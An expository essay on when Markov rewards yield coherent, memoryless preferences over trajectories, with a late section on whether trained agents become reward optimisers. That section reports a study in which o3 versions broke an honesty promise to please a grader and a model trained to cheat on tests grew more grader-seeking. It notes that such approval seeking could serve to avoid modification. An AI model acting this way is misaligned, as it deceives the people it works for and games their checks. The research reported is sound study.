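# Markov reward, coherent preferences over trajectories, and the assumption of memorylessness

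## Trajectories, rewards and what coherence means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent (usually a computer program) learns how to act from a numerical reward it receives after each step. Decision theory is the older study of when choices under uncertainty are consistent with one another. Two questions connect the fields. Does an agent that maximises a total of step-by-step rewards thereby have consistent preferences over whole courses of events? And can every consistent set of such preferences be expressed as step-by-step rewards?

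Suppose an agent takes route A or route B to the same junction, then takes exit C or exit D, which ends the trip. The four possible trips are AC, AD, BC and BD. Each route and each exit has a number, and the agent chooses the trip with the largest total. Exit C has the same number whether the agent came by A or by B. Roughly speaking, this agent must rank the four trips coherently. However, if an agent ranks the trips coherently, we can't always find numbers for the routes and exits that reproduce its ranking, because its preference between the exits may depend on the route it took.

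### States, steps and returns

The usual vocabulary comes from chapter 3, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, and is in a new state. In the junction example, the states are the start, the junction and the two exits, and the actions are the turnings. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from a starting state to a later one, and "history" means the part the agent has already completed.

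A world is Markov when the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto regard this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If route A leaves a car's brakes wet, and wet brakes carry it past exit C, then the state at the junction must include the condition of the brakes as well as the car's location. The definition does not settle whether the state should also include past events that the agent cares about but that do not affect what happens next.

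A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the textbook, this rule depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) start from a more general rule that can depend on the whole history. At the junction, a textbook policy has one entry ("take C"), while a general policy may have two ("take C after A, D after B"). In a given world, a policy determines the probability of every trajectory. A probability distribution over trajectories is called a lottery. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its route and then always exits at C faces the lottery ½AC + ½BC.

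The return of a trajectory is the total of its rewards, often with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Even an endless stream of rewards has a finite total when γ is below 1. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting by γ has the same effect as a 1 − γ chance, at each step, that the whole interaction ends, which is why Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh leave γ out of their set-up. The return from now on can also be written as the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after, and nothing from the agent's past appears in this form.

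A Markov reward assigns each step a number that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office. It receives 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The reward for the fifth rescue is −3, the same as for the first. If the robot's owner minds a run of rescues more than an occasional one, this reward cannot express that unless the state includes a count of rescues.

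### Four axioms and a number for every trajectory

In this field, preferences are "coherent" if they satisfy four conditions on preferences over lotteries that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, von Neumann and Morgenstern had entire plays of a game in mind as the outcomes to compare, so treating a whole trajectory as an outcome is a small extension. The preferences have to cover lotteries because a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't determine how an agent would choose between gambles. For example, if an agent ranks x above y and y above z, we can't tell whether it would rather have y for certain or a coin toss between x and z.

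Write L ≿ M when the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, L ≻ M when it likes L strictly more, and L ~ M when it is indifferent. The axioms hold for all lotteries L, M and N:

- *Completeness*: L ≿ M or M ≿ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- *Independence*: L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves the ranking alone.
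- *Continuity*: if L ≿ M ≿ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p from 0 to 1. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery breaks even with the one in the middle.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks because it allows indifference between two options but not the lack of a view about them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two. Someone may be equally content with an apple or a banana, yet have no view on how justice compares with mercy.

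Independence met with a good deal of suspicion when it was new. To see the intuition for it, suppose the agent prefers AC to BC, and a coin decides whether it gets its choice or has to make the trip BD regardless. The coin has already landed, but nobody has looked. The agent's choice matters only if the coin landed so that it gets its choice, and in that case it prefers AC, so it should still choose AC.

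Suppose BD is a trip that ends in a collision, and AC is slightly nicer than AD. Continuity fails for an agent that won't accept any chance of a collision, however small, to get AC instead of AD, because no probability p makes a gamble between AC and BD exactly as good as AD. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what rewards look like in such cases. Following a result of Hausner's from the 1950s, it replaces the single number with a list of numbers in strict order of priority, so that the second matters only when the first is tied.

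Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem ties the four axioms to a single number per outcome. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, with one number u(τ) for each trajectory τ, such that

L ≿ M exactly when Σ L(τ)u(τ) ≥ Σ M(τ)u(τ).

Here L(τ) is the probability of τ under L, so the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The function u is unique up to positive scaling and an added constant, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

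Break-even probabilities can also be used to find the utilities. Suppose A and C follow the coast, B and D follow the mountains, and a traveller who wants a trip all of one kind ranks AC first, then BD, then BC, then AD. We assign utility 1 to AC and 0 to AD. To find u(BD), we ask at what p the traveller would be indifferent between BD for certain and a gamble with chance p of AC and 1 − p of AD. If the answer is 0.8, then u(BD) = 0.8. If the answer to the same question about BC is 0.3, then u(BC) = 0.3. We can now calculate the expected utility of any lottery over the four trips. For instance, an even chance of BD or AD has expected utility 0.4, so the traveller prefers it to BC for certain.

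The axioms don't limit those four numbers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who use a diagram of the same shape as the junction, point out that these axioms alone allow every ordering of the trajectories, since each trajectory counts as a separate thing with no parts. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about the past, the outcome must include the past. The traveller's wish for C after A and D after B is as coherent as any other, though perhaps odd.

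### The reward hypothesis

These questions might have stayed a minor topic in decision theory without Sutton's conjecture, the reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward. The hypothesis has influenced the field enough that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of its three dogmas.

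Bowling and colleagues observe that the hypothesis is trivially true of coherent preferences if the reward may depend on the whole history. Take the utility function u and let the reward for a step be the increase in u that the step brings about, given everything before it:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h),

where h is the history and t the new step. For the traveller, if we give a half-finished trip a utility of 0 by either route, exit C earns 1 after route A and 0.3 after route B. The totals come out right because the reward has the answer written into it. They also note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward at all. So the hypothesis has content only for a Markov reward, one that the agent can receive or work out from its latest step.

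### Five things called "memoryless"

Writers apply "Markov" and "memoryless" to at least five different things.

| What is memoryless | The condition | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| The world's dynamics | The chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action. | Turning towards C leads to C equally often after A and after B. |
| The reward | The number for a step depends only on that step. | Exit C earns 3, whichever route came before. |
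| The preferences | The agent ranks the continuations from a state the same way whatever path led there. | The agent prefers AC to AD exactly when it prefers BC to BD. |
| The policy | The rule of action looks only at the current state. | The agent always takes C. |
| The standard of rational choice (decision-tree separability) | Whether an option is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. | After route A, only AC and AD bear on whether C is rational. |

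Much of the later argument depends on keeping these distinct, and the easiest mistake is to infer memoryless preferences from a Markov world. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh write that in a Markov world, where the present state holds everything relevant to predicting the future, it seems reasonable that the present state should also hold everything relevant to comparing futures. This is a further assumption, though perhaps a reasonable one, and they add it as a separate axiom. By their account, the world's only role in the theory of utility is to fix which trajectories can occur, and the probabilities play no part. The traveller lives in a Markov world but does not have memoryless preferences. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds a general theory on that combination, including an axiom under which the decision-maker always agrees with his future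 self once the next state is reached. The traveller satisfies something similar. Before setting out, it would want D if it were to take B, and if it does arrive by B, it still wants D.

An agent's policy is a poor guide to its preferences. A traveller free to choose its route can get its favourite trip with the memoryless policy "A at the start, C at the junction", so an observer would see no sign that it cares about the past. Suppose a road closure now forces it onto B half the time, at random. Always taking C then has an expected utility of 0.65 and always taking D has 0.4, while "C after A, D after B" reaches 0.9. The traveller needs memory only in this second case. Conversely, an agent with a Markov reward that is the same for both exits may still follow "C after A, D after B", since it loses nothing by doing so.

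Decision-tree separability concerns what can make an option rational, not what an agent remembers or wants. Gustafsson, who takes the principle from Edward McClennen, relies on it in his money-pump arguments, in which an agent with incoherent preferences ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, takes the principle to mean that agents have no memory. This reading is understandable, because the post objects that the principle rules out settling on a plan in advance and sticking to it, and the principle does deny that a plan can by itself make an option rational. But an agent with a perfect memory can satisfy the principle. When the traveller arrives by B, it can still reach BC or BD, each a whole trip with its past included. It prefers BD, so it takes exit D without needing to consider the branch of the tree it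 left behind. An agent would violate the principle if it preferred AC to AD on reaching the junction, yet counted D as the rational exit because D was the plan.

### From rewards to preferences, and back

The usual way to derive preferences from a reward is to say that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines the ordering this way for any pair of reward and discount, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) does the same for a designer's preferences. This definition describes an agent that maximises expected return, which a trained system may not do. Levine warns that a program trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own utility function, especially outside its training conditions.

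The total reward of a trajectory that never ends may not converge, so comparing policies over such trajectories requires one more convention. Bowling and colleagues compare the total rewards of two policies over the first n steps, and count one policy as preferred if it stays ahead from some n onwards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) classes this sort of rule as semantics, since it defines what it means for a reward to express a preference between policies. Someone has to choose such a rule before proving any theorem about how rewards relate to preferences.

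One can also start with coherent preferences and look for a Markov reward that yields them. For the traveller, let a and b be the rewards for the two routes and c and d the rewards for the two exits, with no discount. The equations a + c = 1 and a + d = 0 imply that c exceeds d by 1, but b + c = 0.3 and b + d = 0.8 imply that d exceeds c by 0.5, so no four numbers satisfy them all. Rescaling the utilities does not help, because c would still have to be greater than d on one route and less than d on the other. A discount does not help either, because it shrinks the gap between c and d by the same factor on both routes. These preferences therefore satisfy all four axioms, but no Markov reward on these states can represent them. Exact theorems establish which coherent preferences do have a Markov reward, and they all add some condition about the past to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

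If an agent passes ten junctions in a row, with two ways onward from each, there are 1,024 possible trajectories, and a coherent agent may assign any value to each. A Markov reward assigns only twenty numbers, one for each way onward from each junction, so it cannot represent every such set of values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) avoids this limit by giving each whole trajectory its own number, without assuming that the number splits into rewards for steps, to allow for human preferences that violate the reward hypothesis.

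Whether a Markov reward is enough also depends on what it has to reproduce. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that one always exists if the goal is only for the agent to follow one particular memoryless policy. The reward can be 1 for every action the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. For the traveller's best plan, this gives AC a total of 2, AD and BC a total of 0, and BD a total of −2. The traveller's favourite trip, AC, comes first, but the all-mountain trip, BD, comes last even though the traveller ranks it second.

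## The case that coherence follows from maximising a Markov reward

An agent that ranks lotteries by their expected return has coherent preferences, because expected returns are real numbers, which are ordered. The proof takes only a few lines, and the harder part is deciding which agents it covers.

### The proof

Take trajectories of finite length, and write G(τ) for the return of trajectory τ. The expected return of a lottery L is V(L) = Σ L(τ)G(τ). The agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when V(L) ≥ V(M), and the four axioms follow:

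- *Completeness*: of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if V(L) ≥ V(M) and V(M) ≥ V(N), then V(L) ≥ V(N).
- *Independence*: mixing N into both lotteries changes the gap between them from V(L) − V(M) to p(V(L) − V(M)). Since p is positive, the gap keeps its sign.
- *Continuity*: if V(L) ≥ V(M) ≥ V(N), the break-even probability is p = (V(M) − V(N)) / (V(L) − V(N)). If V(L) = V(N), all three lotteries tie and any p will do.

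At the junction, let route A earn 2, route B 1, exit C 3 and exit D 0. The four trips have returns of 5 for AC, 4 for BC, 2 for AD and 1 for BD. The agent is indifferent between BC for certain and a gamble with a ¾ chance of AC and a ¼ chance of BD, because both have an expected return of 4. It prefers an even chance of AC or BD, worth 3, to AD, worth 2. Mixing each of these two options equally with BC changes their values to 3.5 and 3, and the preference stays the same.

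This proof doesn't rely on the reward being Markov. It works for any rule that assigns a number to each whole trajectory, including the traveller's utilities from the previous section. So the inference from reward to coherence doesn't assume that the past is irrelevant. The Markov property matters for the further conclusion that the agent's preferences are memoryless.

To see how this conclusion follows, use the slightly more general return that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh work with. Each step t has a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t), which scales everything that comes after it:

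G(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t)G(τ).

An ordinary discount is the case where every multiplier equals γ. Now let h be a history that ends at some state, let L and M be two lotteries over continuations from that state, and let m(h) be the product of the multipliers along h. Applying the formula step by step gives

V(h followed by L) − V(h followed by M) = m(h)(V(L) − V(M)).

If m(h) is positive, the agent ranks L and M the same way after every history. In the example, exit C scores 3 more than exit D after either route. With a multiplier of 0.5 on both routes, the difference would be 1.5.

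The multipliers must be positive. If route B has a multiplier of 0, BC and BD both return 1, so the agent doesn't care which exit it takes after B, although it prefers C after A. A negative multiplier can reproduce the preferences of the traveller who wants a trip all of one kind. Suppose A, B, C and D earn 0, 0.8, 1 and 0, and the multipliers are 1 on A and −0.5 on B. The returns are then 1 for AC, 0 for AD, 0.3 for BC and 0.8 for BD, which are exactly the traveller's utilities. All four axioms hold in both cases, but memorylessness fails.

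Bowling and colleagues allow a multiplier of 0 because a task that ends and restarts needs a way to cut off later rewards. But they assume the multiplier is above 0 when they prove that their conditions imply memoryless preferences.

### Endless trajectories

Some agents act forever, and the running total of their rewards may never converge. Suppose an agent chooses once between two futures. In the first, it moves back and forth between two rooms forever, with a reward of 1 for each trip out and −1 for each trip back. In the second, it receives a reward of 0.5 at the first step and 0 at every later step. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 in the first future and stays at 0.5 in the second.

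Under Bowling and colleagues' rule, one policy is at least as good as another if its expected total is at least as large from some step onwards. The shuttle's total is below the single payment's after every even step and above it after every odd step. Neither policy is therefore at least as good as the other, so completeness fails. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would take the single payment if we raised it to 0.6, but this agent still couldn't rank the two policies.

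Continuity can fail under the same rule. The agent prefers a reward of 1 at every step forever to a single reward of 1, and prefers the single reward to nothing. A gamble that gives the endless reward with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has an expected total of pn after n steps. This total eventually exceeds 1 for any p above 0 and stays at 0 when p = 0, so no value of p makes the agent indifferent between the gamble and the single reward.

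These examples don't contradict Bowling and colleagues' theorem, because its axioms concern lotteries over finite histories, and the agent can compare the totals for any fixed number of steps. The problem arises when the agent has to combine those comparisons into a single preference between two policies. Their rule allows the preference to switch back and forth for a long time, provided it eventually settles, but in these examples it never does.

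Incompleteness of this kind requires a rather special tie. Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher average reward per step eventually takes a permanent lead in total reward. If the averages tie, they compare each policy's total reward in excess of its average. When these excess totals approach limits, the policy with the larger limit takes the permanent lead. Neither result covers the shuttle, because it ties with the single payment at an average of 0 and its excess total has no limit. Continuity fails under less special conditions, since this takes only one option with a higher average than two others that the agent doesn't rank equally.

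Discounting solves the problem when rewards are bounded, because every endless trajectory then has a finite return and the proof works as before. With γ = 0.9, the shuttle has a return of 1/1.9, or about 0.526, so the agent prefers it to the payment of 0.5.

The agent does need to compare final totals, though, rather than wait for one running total to stay ahead. Against a payment of exactly 1/1.9, the shuttle's running total would alternate above and below that amount forever, by smaller and smaller margins. Bowling and colleagues' rule would still give no result, while comparing final totals gives a tie.

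Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead compare discounted returns as γ approaches 1. The shuttle's return is 1/(1 + γ), which approaches 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between the original two futures. Continuity still fails, because any chance of the endless income outweighs a single payment once γ is close enough to 1. The same rewards can give no preference, a preference for the shuttle, or indifference, depending on the convention, which the reward doesn't determine.

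### Objectives other than the average return

The proof of independence relies on the agent caring about its expected return. Bowling and colleagues discuss agents that don't, such as one that maximises one expected total while keeping a second expected total above some limit. To adapt their example to the junction, we can keep the rewards of 2, 1, 3 and 0 and add a second score of −1 for exit C and +1 for exit D. The expected second score must not fall below 0, and the agent prefers any lottery that meets this limit to any that breaks it.

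An even chance of AC or AD meets the limit and has an expected return of 3.5. BC returns 4 but breaks the limit, so the agent prefers the even chance. If each option is mixed half and half with AD, the mixture containing the even chance has an expected return of 2.75 and a second score of 0.5, while the mixture containing BC has an expected return of 3 and a second score of 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the agent now prefers the one containing BC, which violates independence.

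The agent's preferences also violate continuity. BD ranks between the even chance and BC, but adding any chance of BC to the even chance breaks the limit, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as BD. Both scores are Markov, and the incoherence comes from how the agent combines them.

A milder departure is to maximise the expectation of some function of the return. Each trajectory still has a fixed number, so the preferences remain coherent, but they are often no longer memoryless. *The syntax and semantics of goals* mentions the goal of keeping the return within a given range. If the range is 1.5 to 4.5, our agent wants exit D after route A, for a total of 2, and exit C after route B, for a total of 4.

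Even an agent that always prefers a higher return can have this kind of dependence. Suppose it maximises the expected square root of its return and must choose between a third exit, which gives 1.3 for certain, and a coin toss between C and D. After route A, the expected square root is 1.825 for the coin toss and 1.817 for the certain exit, so the agent tosses the coin. After route B, the values are 1.5 and 1.517, so it takes the certain exit.

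*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies objectives of this broader sort. It also restates Bowling and colleagues' result that every Markov reward satisfies the four axioms and a fifth, which concerns how a step scales the comparisons that come after it. The range goal and the square root both fail the fifth. (Penalties on the variance of the return belong with the case for letting preferences depend on the past.)

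Some learning methods add a bonus for acting unpredictably, and it is less clear whether this makes an agent incoherent. Suppose two exits earn the same reward. Independence implies that an agent indifferent between the exits also values a coin toss between them the same as either one, but the bonus makes the agent prefer to toss its own coin. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to randomness that nature supplies before the agent carries out its plan. The axiom then does not cover the agent's own coin tosses, so the bonus does not conflict with it. Calling the agent coherent therefore depends on accepting this exemption for its own randomising.

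### Judging an unfinished trajectory

A finite trajectory may be a completed trip or the beginning of a longer one, and a reward doesn't determine how to judge an unfinished trip. Suppose our agent compares having arrived at the junction by route B with having completed the trip AD. If it counts only the rewards so far, B scores 1 and AD scores 2, so it prefers AD. If it also counts the 3 it can still earn by taking exit C, B scores 4, so it prefers the unfinished trip.

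Both methods give each trajectory a real number, so both rankings are coherent. They are also memoryless, provided the value of the prospects depends only on the last state, because the rewards already earned add the same amount to every continuation.

Marklund and Van Roy examine this choice because AI developers often learn a reward function by asking people which of two short trajectories they prefer. In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step earns a reward of −1. One trajectory takes a single step to the left, and the other takes two steps and gets closer to the treasure. The first has the higher total so far, −1 against −2, but most people would choose the second. Someone who believed that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, would sensibly choose the first.

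They compare three ways of scoring such a trajectory:

- The *partial return* is the sum of the rewards so far.
- The *cumulative advantage* compares the value of each action with the value of the best action available in the same state, and adds up the differences.
- The *bootstrapped return* is the sum of the rewards so far plus the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of the rewards still to come.

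In a world without chance, the cumulative advantage equals the rewards so far plus the true value of the last state, minus the true value of the first. It therefore ranks trajectories from the same starting state in the same order as the bootstrapped return if the person's value estimates are correct. The rankings can differ if the person has false beliefs. Suppose the person wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, and an AI system with a correct model of the grid learns from their choices using the cumulative advantage. The system will conclude that the person finds something at the left edge very rewarding. With the bootstrapped return, it can instead attribute the choices to a mistaken estimate. Similarly, a chess player who prefers trajectories that capture the queen may care only about winning.

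Some evidence suggests that people do look ahead in this way. Marklund and Van Roy cite earlier experiments in which researchers used the partial return to fit reward functions to human choices. The fitted rewards included rewards that people were only anticipating.

The Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which choices between short trajectories reveal the right reward. It assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over endless trajectories, and that the person compares short trajectories by imagining how each would continue. Under these assumptions, some reward function and some set of estimates of how trajectories would continue together reproduce the person's choices, and the reward function in any such pair also represents the person's preferences over endless trajectories.

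This result is useful for learning a reward, but it assumes from the start that the person has preferences of the right form. It also requires that the imagined future eventually stop depending on its starting point. Someone who imagines that exits C and D lead to different permanent outcomes doesn't meet this condition.

The length of a trajectory also matters. Under Marklund and Van Roy's convention, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change how two endless trajectories compare, because both lose the same amount. But when finite trajectories are judged by their rewards so far, the same subtraction makes longer ones worse relative to shorter ones. A reward that perfectly captures someone's preferences over endless trajectories may therefore misrepresent their preferences between a short trajectory and a long one.

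### What behaviour reveals

Applying the proof to every agent whose behaviour maximises some Markov reward would tell us little, because such a reward is very easy to find. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh make any deterministic memoryless policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for following it and −1 for departing from it, whether the policy plays excellent chess or repeatedly walks into a wall. A reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, including policies that depend on the past.

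So we learn very little about an agent from the fact that it maximises *some* Markov reward. We learn more if its policy must be strictly better than the alternatives. Suppose chance decides which route an agent takes to the junction. With positive multipliers, no Markov reward makes "C after A, D after B" strictly better than both "always C" and "always D", because whichever exit is better after A is also better after B.

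Even a strictly optimal policy tells us little about the rest of the agent's ranking. Here are three rewards that all make "A, then C" the uniquely best plan:

| Reward | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2, B = 1, C = 3, D = 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 for A and C, −1 for B and D | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A = 10, B = 0, C = 1, D = 0 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

With the first reward, the agent prefers BC to AD. With the second it is indifferent between them, and with the third it prefers AD. All three agents take route A and then exit C, so we can't tell them apart unless something stops them from taking that path. We could offer them a choice between BC and AD, or between gambles, but then we would be asking about their preferences directly instead of inferring coherence from how they normally act.

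The problem gets worse if we don't know what the agent believes. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that recovers an agent's model of the world from how it responds to many changes in its environment, but the theorem assumes that we already know the agent's utility function. Without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. An agent that takes exit D may like D, or it may believe that exit C is closed.

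### The reward in training and the agent's own goal

Bowling and colleagues distinguish a reward that describes what an agent wants from a reward signal that somebody else uses to train it. In the second case, the reward represents the designer's preferences, so the proof shows that the designer's ranking is coherent. This result extends to the trained agent only if the agent comes to share that ranking.

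*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training an agent with a reward generally won't make it try to maximise that reward. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. According to Turner, this strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and put it away, but doesn't automatically make the robot want the button pressed.

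Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not primarily value reward in this sense. He also claims that we shouldn't think of reward as a kind of utility function. In his view, reward is a means of shaping an agent, and its numbers need not measure how good anything is. If he is right, we can't apply the proof to a trained agent just by plugging in its training reward.

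The obvious objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that primarily pursue genetic fitness. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red objects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites one real example, in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin and it learned to run to the right.

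Another objection relies on theorems showing that certain learning algorithms eventually find a policy that maximises the reward. Turner points out that these theorems hold only under conditions that real agents don't satisfy, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

I think these replies refute the claim that training must produce reward optimisers, but they don't show that it rarely will. Turner himself says the analogy with evolution shows only that the selection argument is too weak on its own. He later added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it plan using a model of the world. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and it calls for proofs or experiments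 to settle the matter. An agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward is a clear case in Gwern's favour.

Turner also said that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when developers start from a pretrained language model. This gap now seems important because pretraining data includes text about rewards and graders, so the model may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

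Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether language models act on their beliefs about what earns reward from a grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved. They did not put these claims in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and act accordingly.

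They applied this method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to finish its work. When the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents claimed the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

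In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The 9% figure is interesting because the late version usually gave up on finishing the task when it believed honesty would score better, which is fairly close to choosing reward over task completion. But this isn't a clean test of Turner's prediction. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, and their method doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. They also stress that a model may pursue the grader's approval in coding tasks but rely on other considerations in ordinary conversation.

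These results make it harder to assume that language models will be indifferent to reward. They don't show that the models maximise expected return, because Højmark and colleagues measured whose preferences a model follows, not how it ranks gambles. A model could put great weight on its score and still violate independence when choosing under risk.

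## Which coherent preferences a Markov reward can represent

### The matching preference

A simpler case than the traveller's is an agent that cares only that its exit matches its route. AC and BD are worth 1 to it, and AD and BC are worth 0. Its preferences are coherent too. A Markov reward would need numbers a and b for the routes and c and d for the exits such that

a + c = 1, b + d = 1, a + d = 0, b + c = 0.

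Adding the first two equations gives a + b + c + d = 2, and adding the last two gives a + b + c + d = 0, so the equations have no solution.

Positive multipliers on the routes don't help, because they can change how much better one exit is than the other but not which exit is better. For the same reason, no Markov reward can rank the trips correctly and get only the differences in value between them wrong.

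The same contradiction appears in two coin tosses, one between AC and BD and the other between AD and BC. Under either toss, the agent takes each route half the time and each exit half the time. A sum of rewards depends only on how often each step occurs, so it gives the two tosses the same value, but the matching agent values the first at 1 and the second at 0.

With the current states, no Markov reward can represent these preferences. Splitting the junction into "junction after A" and "junction after B" would let us assign the missing numbers, and *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* works out the least memory such a split needs.

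Researchers first met this problem in terms of policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* recalls a theorem from 2021 about someone who sorts the memoryless policies of a world into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses the sorting if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the start than every unacceptable one, and some sortings have no such Markov reward. (The informal version of the theorem there claims this for every finite world, which is too strong. In a world with one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action always works.)

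Bowling and colleagues examine two counterexamples from the 2021 work. In the first, the only acceptable policies take different actions in two states, which is the matching preference with the labels changed. In the second, someone prefers one policy to another although the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same lottery over trajectories, so no preference over lotteries can rank one above the other, whether or not it depends on the past.

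### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four to exclude preferences like the matching agent's. Write h·L for the history h followed by the lottery L. For every state s, every history h that ends in s, and all lotteries L and M over what can follow from s,

h·L ≿ h·M exactly when L ≿ M.

The right-hand side concerns an agent that starts at s with no past, so the preferences must also cover trajectories that begin partway through and the empty trajectory, in which nothing happens. The matching agent violates the axiom whatever its preference between the exits when it starts at the junction. If it likes C at least as much as D there, the axiom requires it to do so after route B too, and it doesn't. If it prefers D there, the axiom fails after route A.

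Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that coherent preferences satisfy this axiom if and only if each step t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that, for every trajectory τ that can follow t,

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

The proof from the axiom to the formula goes as follows:

1. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, there is a utility function u. We can add a constant to it, so let the empty trajectory have utility 0.
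2. Take a step t that ends in state s. Every lottery L over what follows from s now has two scores, u(L) without the step and u(t·L) with it. Both are expected utilities.
3. By memorylessness, the two scores rank these lotteries in the same order.
4. Two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. So u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L), with m(t) above 0.
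5. Letting L be the empty trajectory gives r(t) = u(t). The reward for a step is the utility of taking that step and then stopping.

The fourth step contains most of the argument. Suppose X is the best continuation and Y the worst, and the agent is indifferent between a third continuation and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of X and a 0.3 chance of Y. Both scores must reflect this indifference, so each places the third continuation 70% of the way from Y to X. One score can therefore be converted to the other by multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

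For the agent that passes ten junctions with two ways onward from each, this replaces 1,024 separate utilities with at most forty numbers: a reward and a multiplier for each of the twenty ways onward.

An agent with memoryless preferences in a Markov world doesn't need a policy that depends on the past. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider an agent that arrives in a state after history h. Its expected utility is u(h) plus m(h) times the expected utility of the future, where m(h) is the product of the multipliers so far. The agent can't change u(h), and m(h) is positive, so the best policy is whichever one maximises the expected utility of the future. Because the agent's preferences are memoryless, the utility of each future doesn't depend on h, and because the world is Markov, the chances of each future depend only on the present state. The best policy therefore depends only on the present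 state too. The argument also assumes that every policy has a well-defined value, which endless trajectories can prevent.

### What a plain sum requires

The formula still allows the past to affect how much the agent cares about what comes next. Suppose AC is worth 2, BC is worth 1, and AD and BD are worth 0. We can represent these preferences with a reward of 1 for exit C, a reward of 0 for everything else, and a multiplier of 2 on route A and 1 on route B. The agent is memoryless because it prefers C to D after either route, but the difference in value is twice as large after A.

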